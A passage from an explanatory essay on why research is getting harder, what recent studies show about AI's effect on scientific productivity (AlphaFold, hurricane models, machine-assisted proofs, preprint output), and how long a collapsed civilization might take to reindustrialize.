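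None of this rules out a more distant limit on useful ideas. US productivity has a little more than tripled since the 1930s. If useful ideas ran out once productivity reached 100 times today's level, the record so far would look almost the same as if they never ran out. A β of 3 describes how quickly research has become harder over that tripling, and Jones's model assumes that the pattern continues.

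### What has kept research growing

Growth has continued because research effort has grown so fast. US research effort rose by 4.3% a year from the 1930s, while the population grew by just over 1%. Most of the increase therefore came from devoting a larger share of people and money to research.

In another article from 2022, *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, Charles Jones breaks down the roughly 2% yearly growth in US income per person since the 1950s:

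| Source | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| More education | 0.5 |
| A larger share of people in work | 0.2 |
| Better use of people's talents and of capital | 0.3 |
| A larger share of people doing research | 0.7 |
| Population growth | 0.3 |

Only the last line, 0.3 points, could continue indefinitely in his model. The others are one-time gains, even though they have taken decades. Discrimination, for example, once kept most women and Black Americans out of medicine, law and science. Ending it lets talented people into those jobs, but a country can do that only once.

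Years of schooling cannot keep rising indefinitely because people live for a limited time. Americans born in 1875 had about seven years of schooling, and those born a century later had about fourteen. Another seven years would keep the average person in school until about 27 and leave less time to use what they had learned. Poorer countries are still far from that limit.

Population can't grow forever either. At 1% a year, eight billion people would become about 170 trillion in a thousand years. Long before the Earth ran out of room, sustaining that growth would require birth rates well above today's.

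The share of workers doing research would reach its limit much sooner. Suppose that 1% of workers do research today and that research effort keeps growing by 4.3% a year, with spending per researcher rising no faster than wages. Every worker would then be a researcher in about 140 years if the population grows by 1% a year, or in about 87 years if it shrinks by 1% a year.

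## What AI has done for research output so far

A civilization that can't keep adding researchers needs each one to get more done. Scientists have used AI for decades, but its large effects are recent, and the best studies of them cover only a few years. Some of these studies concern narrow tools such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's predictor of protein structures, and others concern general models such as Claude and ChatGPT. A rule that allowed only narrow AI would exclude the general models.

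### AlphaFold and protein biology

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does in a cell. Finding that shape in a laboratory can take years and cost $100,000 or more. In fifty years, biologists had found the shapes of about 130,000 different proteins. In July 2021, DeepMind released hundreds of thousands of predicted shapes.

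*How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) found that laboratories kept solving protein structures at the same rate after AlphaFold could predict them. One reason is that the predictions contain errors. In a comparison that Hill and Stein cite, about 10% of the amino acids whose positions AlphaFold predicted with the highest confidence were misplaced. AlphaFold also usually predicts a protein's default shape, while a biologist may need to know how that shape changes when a drug attaches. Hill and Stein add that some experts may prefer to keep doing what they are good at.

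AlphaFold did make the laboratory work easier. The quickest way to turn X-ray measurements into a structure is to start from the known structure of a similar protein. For proteins with no similar relative, just under half of projects used this shortcut before 2021. The share then rose by 21 percentage points, because an AlphaFold prediction could serve as the starting point.

Biologists in neighboring fields responded too. Only about 8% of the proteins in Hill and Stein's data had a laboratory structure before AlphaFold, so its predictions provided new information about the others. Research papers on those others rose by 16–25% relative to papers on the 8%, and the gap had reached 35–40% by 2024. Kellogg Insight's *What happens when AI transforms a specialized field overnight* describes a team studying zebrafish reproduction that had identified a key protein but lacked the expertise to find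 its structure. AlphaFold's prediction let the team continue its work.

This is good evidence that a narrow tool can unblock research. It is weaker evidence that there is more research in total, since some biologists may have switched from one protein to another. Even if nobody switched, a rise of 16–25% for the less-studied proteins would mean roughly 6–14% more protein research overall, because each of the already solved proteins had attracted 9 to 18 times as many papers as the others. Hill and Stein also found no increase in early drug tests on the newly predicted proteins, although the data are noisy. They suspect that drug developers first need to know what these proteins do, which people are still finding out.

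Mohnen and Gans (2026) are more worried about the direction of laboratory work in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*. They compared proteins that AlphaFold predicts well with ones it predicts badly. After AlphaFold's release, new laboratory structures for a fully predicted protein rose by 41%, and further work on proteins that already had a structure rose by 64%. First structures of unsolved proteins didn't increase, and most of the proteins solved for the first time tended to be close relatives of solved ones. If the total stayed flat, as Hill and Stein found, laboratories must have moved effort away from the badly predicted proteins. But Hill and Stein cite a study by Qian in which researchers moved toward them, so the question is still open.

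Which proteins people study matters a good deal for a society that builds only narrow AI. AlphaFold learned from structures that people had determined in laboratories, and its successors will too. If people mostly study proteins similar to those they already know, later versions will have more data but may be no better at predicting the structures of unfamiliar proteins.

### Hurricane forecasts

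Weather forecasting is a second narrow case, with a long record for comparison. In August 2026, Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) announced that the company's model made three-day forecasts of tropical cyclones that were on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. The company equates this with about a decade of ordinary progress.

Figures from outside the company support a similar conclusion. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, the US National Hurricane Center's review of its own forecasts, found that DeepMind's model slightly beat the center's predictions of Atlantic storm tracks up to three days ahead in 2025. Its lead grew the next season, and by early September its five-day track errors were up to 30% smaller than the center's, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026).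 Forecasters had cut five-day errors by 60–70% over the previous twenty years, and at that pace a further 30% cut would have taken about six to eight years. The model only matched the official forecasts of storm strength, and a method that combines several models did better than both.

People contributed a lot to DeepMind's hurricane model. The company developed it with forecasters from the hurricane center and other weather agencies, and trained it on decades of atmospheric data and records of nearly 5,000 storms. Forecasters still decide what to tell the public. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September, DeepMind's model had the smallest errors overall, but its predicted track jumped around between runs. The official forecast moved steadily east, which is more useful to someone deciding whether to evacuate an island.

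In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett's answer to whether AI will replace human forecasters is "a resounding 'no'". He also says the official forecast is more skillful than any single model, but the track errors from 2026 no longer support that claim. Forecasters' judgment about warnings is a better reason to keep them. So far, the same number of forecasters have produced better forecasts with AI, which doesn't show that fewer could do the job.

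### Two proofs and a disputed discovery

The most impressive results from general models are in mathematics. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that he found it with Claude. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge says he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

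The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Reading it at one line a second without stopping would take a person more than six months. Lean's community certified the proof the next day and announced this in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A version of 76,000 lines, which would take about 21 hours to read at the same speed, followed within the week. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed both versions in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

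Two weeks later, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology, the study of shapes. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) describes six papers that construct exotic spheres, which can be stretched and bent into the ordinary four-dimensional sphere, but not smoothly. The main result also has a proof in Lean.

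In both cases, mathematicians had chosen the question long before and stated it exactly, and a computer could check the answer without an experiment. Few other fields meet all these conditions, so the proofs are better evidence of what AI can do for mathematics than of what it can do for medicine.

A biological result from the same autumn is harder to judge. In September, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents, searching DNA databases for 21 hours, had found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defense that biologists adapted for editing genes. In CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026), Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre didn't allege deliberate copying,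 and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic had already told The New York Times, for *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), that it doesn't train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team can't read them.

As of early October, nobody knew what the enzymes do. A fast database search may therefore have created work for laboratories, much as AlphaFold did for biologists studying unfamiliar proteins. Human expertise also seems to matter in choosing what to pursue. Bazzichi and colleagues cite studies of drug companies in which AI helped most when a firm's own experts knew the field well enough to filter out false leads.

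### Whether language models make scientists more productive

Famous results show what AI can do at its best, but a shortage of researchers affects all of science, so AI's effect on ordinary scientists matters too. The best-known study of that effect, *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025), uses 2.1 million preprints, which are papers that authors post online before peer review. The researchers built a detector that recognizes AI's typical word choices in abstracts. They dated each author's adoption of AI to the first paper it flagged, then compared adopters with similar authors who had no flagged papers.

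After adopting AI, authors posted 36% more papers on arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), 53% more on bioRxiv (biology) and 60% more on SSRN (social sciences). The increase was as high as 89% for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, which suggests that much of the help was with writing in English.

Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, found a problem with dating an author's adoption of AI from their first flagged paper. If the detector flagged papers at random, an author would be most likely to get a first flag in a busy month. The month before it can't contain any flagged papers, so it was probably a quiet one. Later months then look productive by comparison, even if nothing has changed. In the simplest version of their model, flagging 14.7% of papers at random, the detector's actual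 rate, creates a false rise in output of about 17%. When Renault and colleagues replaced the detector with a search for the words "data", "paper" and "find", the effect was about as large.

The original researchers, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026), replied in August with *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*. They accept that the problem is real but show that it doesn't explain the whole increase. Authors whom the detector flagged in 2023 posted 17–25% more papers in the first half of 2024 than in the first half of 2022. This comparison avoids the dating problem, but it has no control group, so it includes any general rise in submissions. A stricter comparison, whose control group includes authors who adopted AI later, gives an increase of about 7%, which the researchers consider a lower bound.

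The gain was therefore probably smaller than the first study suggested, perhaps between 7% and 25%. AI may not have caused all of that gain, since scientists with a lot to write have more reason to adopt it. The data also end in June 2024, before models that reason at length were available, so they are weak evidence of how much the models of late 2026 help scientists.

### What scientists do with the help

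Researchers can use a better tool to do more work with the same number of people or the same work with fewer. A shrinking society would need to save a good deal of labor in the second way.

The longest-running data mostly covers older, narrower AI systems. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, identified 310,957 papers that used AI among 41.3 million natural-science papers. The version that *Nature* accepted covers 1980 to 2025. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received almost five times as many citations. Some of this difference must come from selection, because productive, well-funded scientists tend to get new tools first, but a gap remained among scientists with similar early careers.

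AI papers also had smaller teams, by 1.3 people on average. Junior scientists, meaning those who hadn't yet led a project, made up about two thirds of the difference. Needing fewer junior scientists helps a country with few young people in the short run. It is less helpful later if people learn to lead projects by working on a senior scientist's.

The same study found that AI papers cover a narrower range of topics. Hao and colleagues used a language model to map papers so that similar ones were close together, then measured how widely equal-sized batches spread. Batches of AI papers spread 4.63% less widely, apparently because scientists use AI most where data are plentiful. AI papers were only 0.75% of the total, so science as a whole need not have narrowed by that much. The narrowing could matter more if most research came to depend on such tools. General models may have a different effect,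 because Kusumegi and colleagues found that researchers who adopted them cited more books, and that the papers they cited had slightly fewer citations.

In economics, AI seems to have made projects bigger. Fourie (2026), in *AI and the research assistant*, used a collection of 56,585 working papers to compare papers by the same economist that did and didn't disclose the use of AI. Papers that disclosed it credited 0.55 more research assistants, on top of an average of 0.83, and were about a tenth longer, with about 70% of the extra length in the appendices. The extra assistants appeared only where economists had used AI for tasks such as coding and data analysis, not where they had used it only for writing.

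Fourie's explanation is that when AI makes analysis easier, economists are tempted to do more of it and then need help with the bigger project. The evidence is suggestive but limited. Economists choose whether to disclose AI use, and acknowledgments don't record how many hours an assistant worked. Economists may also use AI on projects that would have been large anyway. But across the institutions in the study, the share of papers crediting any assistant stayed at 27–32% from 2022 to 2026, while disclosed AI use rose from nothing to about one paper in six, so AI had not visibly replaced assistants by then.

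Fourie's own method suggests the opposite. Fourie is the paper's only human author, and credits Gemini with drafting the text, Claude with editing it, and GPT-6 Astra with helping to prepare the code. A society short of economists might use this arrangement more than a society that can still hire assistants.

### More activity, fewer finished results

In software, AI has increased effort much more than results. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) adds that downloads didn't rise to match.

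A simple calculation shows how both numbers could be true. Suppose that coding takes 36% of the work behind a release, that AI makes it 2.8 times as fast, and that the other 64% takes as long as ever. The work for each release then falls to

0.64 + 0.36/2.8 = 0.77

of what it was, so the same people can make 1.3 times as many releases. If AI made coding instant, they could make at most 1/0.64, or about 1.6, times as many. This is the bottleneck problem again, though the real shares of work are unknown, and some of the extra code may have been of no use to anyone.

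The number of scientific papers is closer to a measure of coding activity than of finished software, because a paper may report a discovery or almost nothing. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), arXiv reported that monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. Discoveries almost certainly did not double too. Moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope", and from October 1 arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month as a stopgap. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that submissions rose anyway, to 42,152 in October. The cap allows 24 papers a year and few scientists write more than that, so the growth probably comes from many people each submitting a little more.

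Some of the extra papers are careless. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) examines authors who cite works that don't exist, a typical mistake of language models. From the years before 2023 to 2025, these authors' output grew 1.9 times as much on arXiv as that of similar authors without such citations, and 3.1 times as much on SSRN. These multiples may be too high, for much the same reason that Renault and colleagues gave. Someone who writes many papers in 2025 has more chances to include a false citation and so be counted in this group.

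Careless papers also take up other people's time. Kusumegi and colleagues found that more complex prose was associated with a better chance of publication in papers written without AI, but a worse chance in AI-assisted papers. Editors who once took polished writing as a sign of careful work now have to read more closely, and they have more papers to read. In a shrinking society, fewer and fewer people would be available to do this checking.

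### A jump or a lasting rate

In the worked example, each researcher's output has to rise by 1% a year to offset the shrinking population, and by 4% a year to keep income growing at today's rate. The table shows how long each measured gain would meet those requirements if it were a real gain in research.

| One-time gain | Lasts at 1% a year | Lasts at 4% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 7% (preprints, strictest estimate) | 7 years | 2 years |
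| 25% (preprints, highest estimate in the reply) | 22 years | 6 years |
| 30% (software releases) | 26 years | 7 years |
| 180% (coding activity, highest estimate) | 103 years | 26 years |

These gains arrived within a few years, so the recent pace for the people involved has been well above 1% a year and probably above 4%. That would be very encouraging if it lasted.

A few years of data can't show whether AI will keep raising research productivity. If a tool made each user 30% more productive, once, and never improved, the jump would be obvious if every researcher adopted it in the same month. But if the share of researchers using it rose steadily from zero to 100% over six years, average productivity would grow by about 4.5% a year and then stop. During those six years, the data would look the same as lasting growth, at a rate slightly higher than a shrinking civilization needs.

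To tell a one-time jump in productivity from steady growth, researchers could follow people who have used the same tool for a long time and see whether they keep getting more productive. Researchers can rarely do this because companies replace their models every few months. A series of one-time jumps then looks like steady growth, but it continues only as long as companies keep releasing new models.

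Hurricane forecasts improved fairly steadily for twenty years, and then DeepMind's model added about ten years' worth of improvement at once. If progress then returned to its old pace, forecasts in 2036 would be as good as they would otherwise have been in 2046, and they would stay ten years ahead. That would be a large and permanent benefit, but forecasts wouldn't improve any faster than before.

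Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* that breakthroughs usually lead to a rise in new ideas, followed by a decline. They studied 7.2 million computer-science papers from 1990 to 2025 and counted a noun as a new idea when it first appeared in at least ten papers in two consecutive years. The share of new ideas rose sharply after AI advances in 2012 and 2017, and then declined. The stock of ideas in use also fell at the end of each cycle, more steeply the second time. Structural biology went through the same cycle after AlphaFold.

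Counting new nouns is a crude way to measure ideas, since a field can make progress without inventing new words. The pattern may also be due to crowding rather than a shortage of ideas. More than half of the computer scientists who changed subfield moved into AI, and ten thousand people working on one approach will tend to find the same things. A government could reduce crowding by funding less fashionable work. Still, the pattern is a reason not to assume that any boom will continue at the rate of its first few years.

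### If models stayed at today's level

The gains would continue after a freeze. The effects of the AlphaFold predictions that biologists received in 2021 and 2022 were still growing in 2024, because scientists had to hear about the tool, learn to trust it and design new projects around it. By the end of Hill and Stein's data, among new X-ray structures solved by the shortcut for proteins without a known relative, more than half were solved starting from an AlphaFold prediction.

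General models have at least as much room for further gains. In the latest months of Fourie's data, only about one economics paper in five disclosed any AI use, although many economists surely use it without saying so. A model that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis can also work on thousands of less famous problems. If people eventually learned to get twice as much research out of today's models, the gain would equal 18 years of improvement at 4% a year, or 70 years at 1%.

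But the biggest recent advances came from better models and couldn't have come from wider use of the old ones. Kusumegi and colleagues' data end in mid-2024, when language models mostly helped scientists to write. If the world had stopped improving AI then, scientists would have kept finding uses for those models, but they would have had none capable of the proofs of late 2026. Stopping today would presumably prevent similar advances, though nobody can say which ones.

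The exact date of a freeze would matter too, because AI is improving so fast that a few months could determine which problems a civilization can solve for the next century. OpenAI's topology results, for example, came from an internal model, which might be excluded by an agreement that allowed only models already in public service.

A society with only narrow AI could retrain its hurricane models on each new season's storms and its protein models on each new structure. How fast the models improved would depend partly on the data people collected, so having fewer laboratories would slow their improvement too. Somebody would also have to notice that a problem such as protein folding suits a specialized tool, and then build one. AlphaFold learned from fifty years of laboratory structures, and few other fields have comparable data.

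## Whether a collapsed civilization could rebuild

A civilization that stagnates or shrinks can still change course, but one that loses its industry in a war or pandemic may never be able to if the survivors' descendants can't industrialize again. Most writers who have studied the problem expect the descendants to succeed, but estimates of how long it would take range from a century to tens of thousands of years.

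### Enough people

A very small group could repopulate the Earth. In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?*, Luisa Rodriguez puts the minimum viable population, the smallest with enough genetic variety to last, at 100 to 1,000 people. Today's 10 million Ashkenazi Jews descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago, although they have higher rates of some inherited diseases. A disaster that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave 800,000 survivors.

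Rodriguez estimates that existing food and supplies could last these 800,000 survivors well over a decade, until the goods spoiled, while four billion survivors of a milder disaster would run out within about a year. Rodriguez doubts that critical systems would fail everywhere after the milder disaster, but if they did, fighting over food might reduce the four billion to between 10 and 100 million.

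Extinction is still unlikely, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose 8 million people survive in 800 separate groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. The chance that every group dies out is 0.99<sup>800</sup>, or about 1 in 3,000. This assumes that the groups' fates are independent. If something such as a long-lasting change in climate has a 5% chance of killing every group, the chance of extinction is at least 5% however many groups there are. Rodriguez thinks extinction becomes more likely than not only when the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 8,000 and 80,000.

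### Farming

Hunting and gathering could feed only about 10 million people worldwide. Good traditional farming might feed up to three billion. One to two billion people already live by subsistence farming, and Rodriguez expects that more than 50 million of them could carry on without any help from industry. City dwellers would have a harder time. European explorers with plenty of supplies have starved in places where local people ate well, because they didn't know how to find food there. Survivors would have manuals, though, and Rodriguez found that one popular survival handbook contained almost all the facts that would have saved several of these expeditions.

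A nuclear winter could stop ordinary farming across most of the Northern Hemisphere for up to ten years. Models of a war between the United States and Russia show temperatures falling by 10–30°C there but by only 5–10°C in the Southern Hemisphere, though scientists dispute these models. According to the *End Notes* to MacAskill's book, Australia's farms produce six times as many calories as its people eat, and New Zealand's produce four times as many.

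Jehn (2024), in a post on recovery times, notes that farming took about 2,000 years to develop in the Near East. Jehn doubts that people would necessarily develop it again if it disappeared altogether, because modern humans had lived for nearly 200,000 years without it. But much of those 2,000 years presumably went into turning wild plants into crops, which survivors would inherit. Many farmers now sow hybrids, whose seeds give uneven harvests, so survivors would need older varieties from seed vaults or farmers who still grow them.

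Rodriguez wrote a separate draft on recovery in 2019–20, later posted on the EA Forum, in which she expected farming to return within years if the climate was suitable. She has since become more pessimistic, mainly because extreme global warming could make farming difficult for hundreds of thousands of years. The *End Notes*, however, say that even with 15°C of warming, North America, Europe and China would stay below the temperatures that kill the major food crops. But crops that survive can still yield badly, and farmers without machines would have to work in the heat.

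### Recoveries in history

In the fourteenth century, the Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of Europeans, and about a tenth of humanity. Europe's population recovered within two centuries. In *The Precipice*, Ord treats this as evidence that civilization can withstand enormous losses. Hiroshima regained its earlier population within about a decade of the atomic bombing in 1945.

Neither case resembles a worldwide collapse. Plague kills people but leaves their tools, buildings and fields intact, and Hiroshima could get food, steel and engineers from the rest of Japan. The city of Rome had no such support after the western empire fell, and took about 1,400 years to exceed its ancient peak of a million people.

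Archaeologists have also studied much older declines by estimating past populations from the number of radiocarbon-dated remains, since more people leave more remains. According to Jehn, a 2024 study by Riris and colleagues used this method for the past 30,000 years and found that most declines lasted 100–500 years, and the longest about 2,000. Societies that had suffered more declines recovered faster, but modern civilization has had little experience of them.

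The closest precedent for losing 90% of a population is the European conquest of the Americas, where disease and violence killed up to that share in some regions. Populations there stayed low for centuries. But the conquerors remained and kept the survivors from recovering, which wouldn't necessarily happen after a pandemic.

Luke Kemp, who studies societal collapse at Cambridge, argues in *Goliath's Curse* (2025) that historians' picture of collapse relies too much on the elites who lost most by it. According to Jehn's review, *The people's history of collapse* (2025), Kemp thinks the fall of an early state often freed ordinary farmers from taxes, war and slavery. Kemp says in Burlington Gazette's *History is best told as a story of organized crime* that people "got taller and healthier" after Rome fell. A reader of Jehn's review replied that these changes may have had more to do with disease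 spreading less in smaller populations with less trade, and that other signs of welfare got worse.

According to Penguin Random House's summary of *Goliath's Curse*, Kemp thinks a modern collapse would probably be long-lasting and worse than any before. States now have nuclear weapons, and all economies depend on one another. When earlier empires fell, farmers still knew how to grow food, and before industrialization 50–80% of people worked in agriculture. Today only about a quarter do, and in rich countries only a few percent.

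### Knowledge and the case of Tasmania

Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia about 12,000 years ago. Its people, who numbered a few thousand when Europeans arrived, gradually lost some of their technology. Bone tools became rarer and disappeared about 3,500 years ago. Fish had once been the second most important food after seals at one long-occupied site, but when Captain Cook's men offered some in 1777, the Tasmanians reacted with disgust.

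The anthropologist Joseph Henrich blames the small population. In his account, each generation tries to copy its most skilled members, and most learners fall short. In a large population, a few surpass their teachers through talent or luck, and the next generation copies them. In a small one, this may happen too rarely to make up for the errors. In Henrich's model, average skill changes in each generation by

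Δ*z* = −*a* + *b*(0.58 + ln *N*),

where *N* is the number of learners, *a* is how far a typical copy falls short, and *b* is how much copies vary. Skill declines if *N* is below *e*<sup>*a*/*b* − 0.58</sup>. If *a* is seven times *b*, that threshold is about 600 people. If *a* is ten times *b*, it is about 12,000. A somewhat harder craft can therefore require a population twenty times as large.

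Other archaeologists doubt that Tasmanians stopped fishing and making bone tools because their population was small. Tasmanians could hunt fatty seals, so lean fish may not have been worth catching, and a change in climate or clothing could have made bone tools less useful. Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. Pacific islands with larger populations had more elaborate fishing gear, but among hunter-gatherers, a harsh environment predicted elaborate tools better than population size did.

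The Tasmanians also had no books. According to Rodriguez's EA Forum draft, the world has 2.6 million libraries, about 700,000 of them in countries without nuclear weapons or nuclear allies. The *End Notes*, using limited data, count at least 230,000 in those countries. After the Second World War, Harvard's president asked the university's librarian how to preserve civilization's records through a nuclear war. The librarian sketched a plan to microfilm 500,000 volumes, but the two dropped it, partly because they expected libraries in small university towns to survive anyway.

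Books alone don't preserve skills like surgery and toolmaking, which people learn mostly by practicing beside someone who already knows how. People on the Torres Islands in the Pacific forgot how to build seaworthy canoes and were stranded. Even a surviving example may not be enough to recover a skill. Europeans largely lost the ability to build in concrete and didn't regain it until 1824, although the Pantheon's concrete dome was still standing in Rome. Still, survivors would benefit greatly from simple written facts, such as that germs cause disease, or that sugar and salt in clean water can save someone with severe diarrhea.

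### How much coal is left

The most common reason to doubt a second industrial revolution is the lack of accessible fuel. The first one ran on coal that miners could reach with simple tools, and they dug up the easiest seams long ago. Lewis Dartnell, who wrote *The Knowledge*, a guide to rebuilding civilization, told 80,000 Hours that the easily accessible oil is also gone, so survivors would have to develop along a different path.

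However, modern machinery has uncovered coal that early miners never touched. The *End Notes* compare past fossil fuel use with the coal that surface mines could still reach in 2010. Both amounts are in exajoules (an exajoule is a billion billion joules).

| | Exajoules |
|---|---|
| Surface coal left in 2010 | 7,800 |
| Fossil fuels burned worldwide, 1800–1980 | 7,400 |
| Fossil fuels burned worldwide, 1800–1850 | 44 |
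| Coal left in one Wyoming mine, North Antelope Rochelle | 24 |

In 2010, the world had enough surface coal to repeat its industrial history up to 1980. This was more than 170 times as much coal as it burned in the first half of the nineteenth century.

Coal within reach of surface mines is being used up. The world burns roughly 165 exajoules of coal a year, about two fifths of it from surface mines, so surface mining has probably used about 1,000 exajoules since 2010. The remaining 6,800 exajoules would last about a century at that pace, or about 40 years if surface mines had to supply all the coal. These figures are rough because the survey behind them is old and mining companies count coal as a reserve only if it is worth digging at current prices.

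Surface coal also isn't always easy to dig. Rodriguez points out in a draft that a single mine, North Antelope Rochelle, produced about 100 million tons in 2018, double what Britain mined in 1850. But its operators used giant shovels and trucks to clear away tens of meters of earth and rock. Survivors with picks could work the exposed coal in an abandoned pit if it hadn't flooded, but they would struggle to open a new one. Coal from North Antelope Rochelle is also too low in grade to make coke, the fuel that most blast furnaces use.

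Ord is more optimistic because abandoned mines and stockpiles might be easier to reach than coal was in the eighteenth century. That is true for the first survivors, but an open-pit mine may not stay usable for the thousand years recovery could take.

### Charcoal, water power and scrap

When asked whether a society could industrialize without fossil fuels, Dartnell answered, "maybe – but it would be extremely difficult" (Long Now Foundation's *How hard would it be to restart civilization from scratch*). The main obstacle is the large amount of heat needed to smelt iron and make glass, cement or fertilizer. Industry would still have to burn fuel, because mirrors that concentrate sunlight can hardly match a blast furnace, as Dartnell explains in an essay excerpted in Isegoria's *Can civilisation reboot without fossil fuels?*.

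A collapsed civilization could replace coal with charcoal, which is made by heating wood with little air. Charcoal burns hotter than coal, and Brazil still smelts some of its iron with it, but growing the wood takes a lot of land. A hectare of managed woodland grows about 5 tonnes of dry wood a year, which contains about 90 gigajoules of energy. The 50 million tonnes of coal that Britain mined in 1850 contained about 1.35 billion gigajoules. Replacing that coal with firewood would have taken 15 million hectares of woodland, or about 70% of the island. Replacing it with charcoal would have taken more than the whole island, because simple kilns waste at least half of the wood's energy.

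If a collapse left 80 million survivors, and each used as much energy as the average person does today, they would need about 6 exajoules a year. Less than 2% of the world's forests could grow enough firewood to supply that, or about 4% if the wood were made into charcoal. Wood would be plentiful early on, and the difficulty would be cutting and hauling it. Eight billion people using energy at the same rate would need more wood than all the world's forests can grow, so a recovering society would need another source of energy as its population rose.

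Wind and water could provide electricity. During the Bosnian War, people made floating generators from car alternators and other scavenged parts. According to Rodriguez's draft, a traditional windmill that researchers fitted with a generator produced more than 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year, while the average European uses 40,000 kilowatt-hours of energy a year and the average American uses 90,000. Maintaining a modern European way of life would therefore take about one windmill per person, so survivors would need big dams or modern turbines, or would have to use much less energy.

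The *End Notes* mention that Argentina and Brazil at first relied mainly on hydropower, oil and gas rather than coal. So a country can skip coal, but these two could buy turbines and machinery from countries that had used it.

Dartnell notes, in a passage reprinted in Subrealism's *your species cannot reboot its civilizational OS without fossil fuels* (2016), that the first steam engines wasted almost all their fuel, and that people could afford to keep improving them only because coal was cheap. Without cheap coal, survivors might never get enough practice to learn to build better engines. But they would have one big advantage, since they could start from drawings and wrecked examples of designs that took the first engineers two centuries to reach.

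Metals are a much smaller problem than fuel, because earlier generations have already mined and refined them. Ord remarks that reforging iron from old railings is much easier than smelting it from ore. The world's buildings, vehicles and machines contain about 30 billion tonnes of steel. Salvaging just 1% of it would provide as much metal each year as the world's iron production in 1850, for about 60 years. Some of the steel would rust away, but thick pieces could last for centuries. In the 1980s, a machinist built a complete metalworking shop from charcoal, clay, sand and scrap, and many hobbyists have since copied him.

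### Whether industry would come back

Farming began independently in several parts of the world, but industrialization started only once, in Britain. Industrialization may therefore require a rare combination of conditions. But this may be weak evidence, because British methods spread so fast that nobody else had time to industrialize independently.

Some historians think a growing market is enough for a society to industrialize, and that Rome or Song China could have done it with better luck. In the eleventh century, the Chinese had blast furnaces, printing with movable type and water-powered textile machines. Others think Britain also needed cheap coal, high wages, colonies and a culture that respected invention. The *End Notes* give the discouraging example of the Americas, where by 1500 people had farmed for thousands of years without coming close to industry. But unlike them, survivors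 of a collapse would know that industry was possible.

In an EA Forum draft, Rodriguez estimates that if history started over from the beginning of farming, an industrial revolution would take about 10,000 years on average, with a 90% chance of it taking between 500 and 30,000 years. She then estimates how much faster or slower the survivors of a collapse would industrialize.

| Influence on the pace of recovery | Low estimate | High estimate |
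|---|---|---|
| Depleted resources and leftover equipment | 0.5 times | 1.5 times |
| Surviving knowledge | 1.1 times | 2 times |
| Faster population growth | 1.1 times | 3 times |
| Surviving institutions and values | 5 times | 10 times |
| Possible hostility to technology | 0.9 times | 1 time |
| All of them multiplied | 2.7 times | 90 times |

Dividing 10,000 years by these totals gives a recovery time of roughly 100 to 3,700 years. A more pessimistic version assumes that Britain's Industrial Revolution came unusually early, and gives 1,000 to 33,000 years.

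Most of the speedup comes from institutions and values, such as property rights and the scientific method, and Rodriguez calls that estimate very speculative. Without their contribution, the range for the main case becomes about 1,100 to 18,000 years, and the upper end is longer than it took the first time. Nobody knows whether respect for science would survive fifty generations without laboratories, though some institutions, such as religions and legal traditions, have outlasted states. Even if a patent system survived, it would do little for a few thousand farmers with no inventors among them.

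Jehn estimates how long rebuilding would take by adding up typical durations from history. Going from hunting and gathering to farming took about 2,000 years, from early farming to a complex preindustrial state 2,500, and from there to a modern economy 500. The total is 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. Survivors who kept their crops could skip most of the first stage, and with books they might shorten the others. China cut the share of its workers in agriculture from about 80% to 25% in 50 years, but it could buy machines and expertise from industrial countries, which survivors could not do. Jehn thinks survivors would likely get back to a preindustrial society, but is quite uncertain whether they would reach a modern economy.

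Rodriguez's draft gives a 97–99.99% chance that humanity would recover before a natural disaster wiped it out. This estimate assumes that people would always rebuild industry if they survived long enough, so the only risk it covers is extinction. If there is a 10% chance that people can't industrialize again because they lack fuel or some essential skill, the overall chance of recovery is at most 90%. Rodriguez warned that parts of the draft were probably wrong, and by the time she posted it, she thought lasting stagnation was somewhat more likely than she had when she wrote it.

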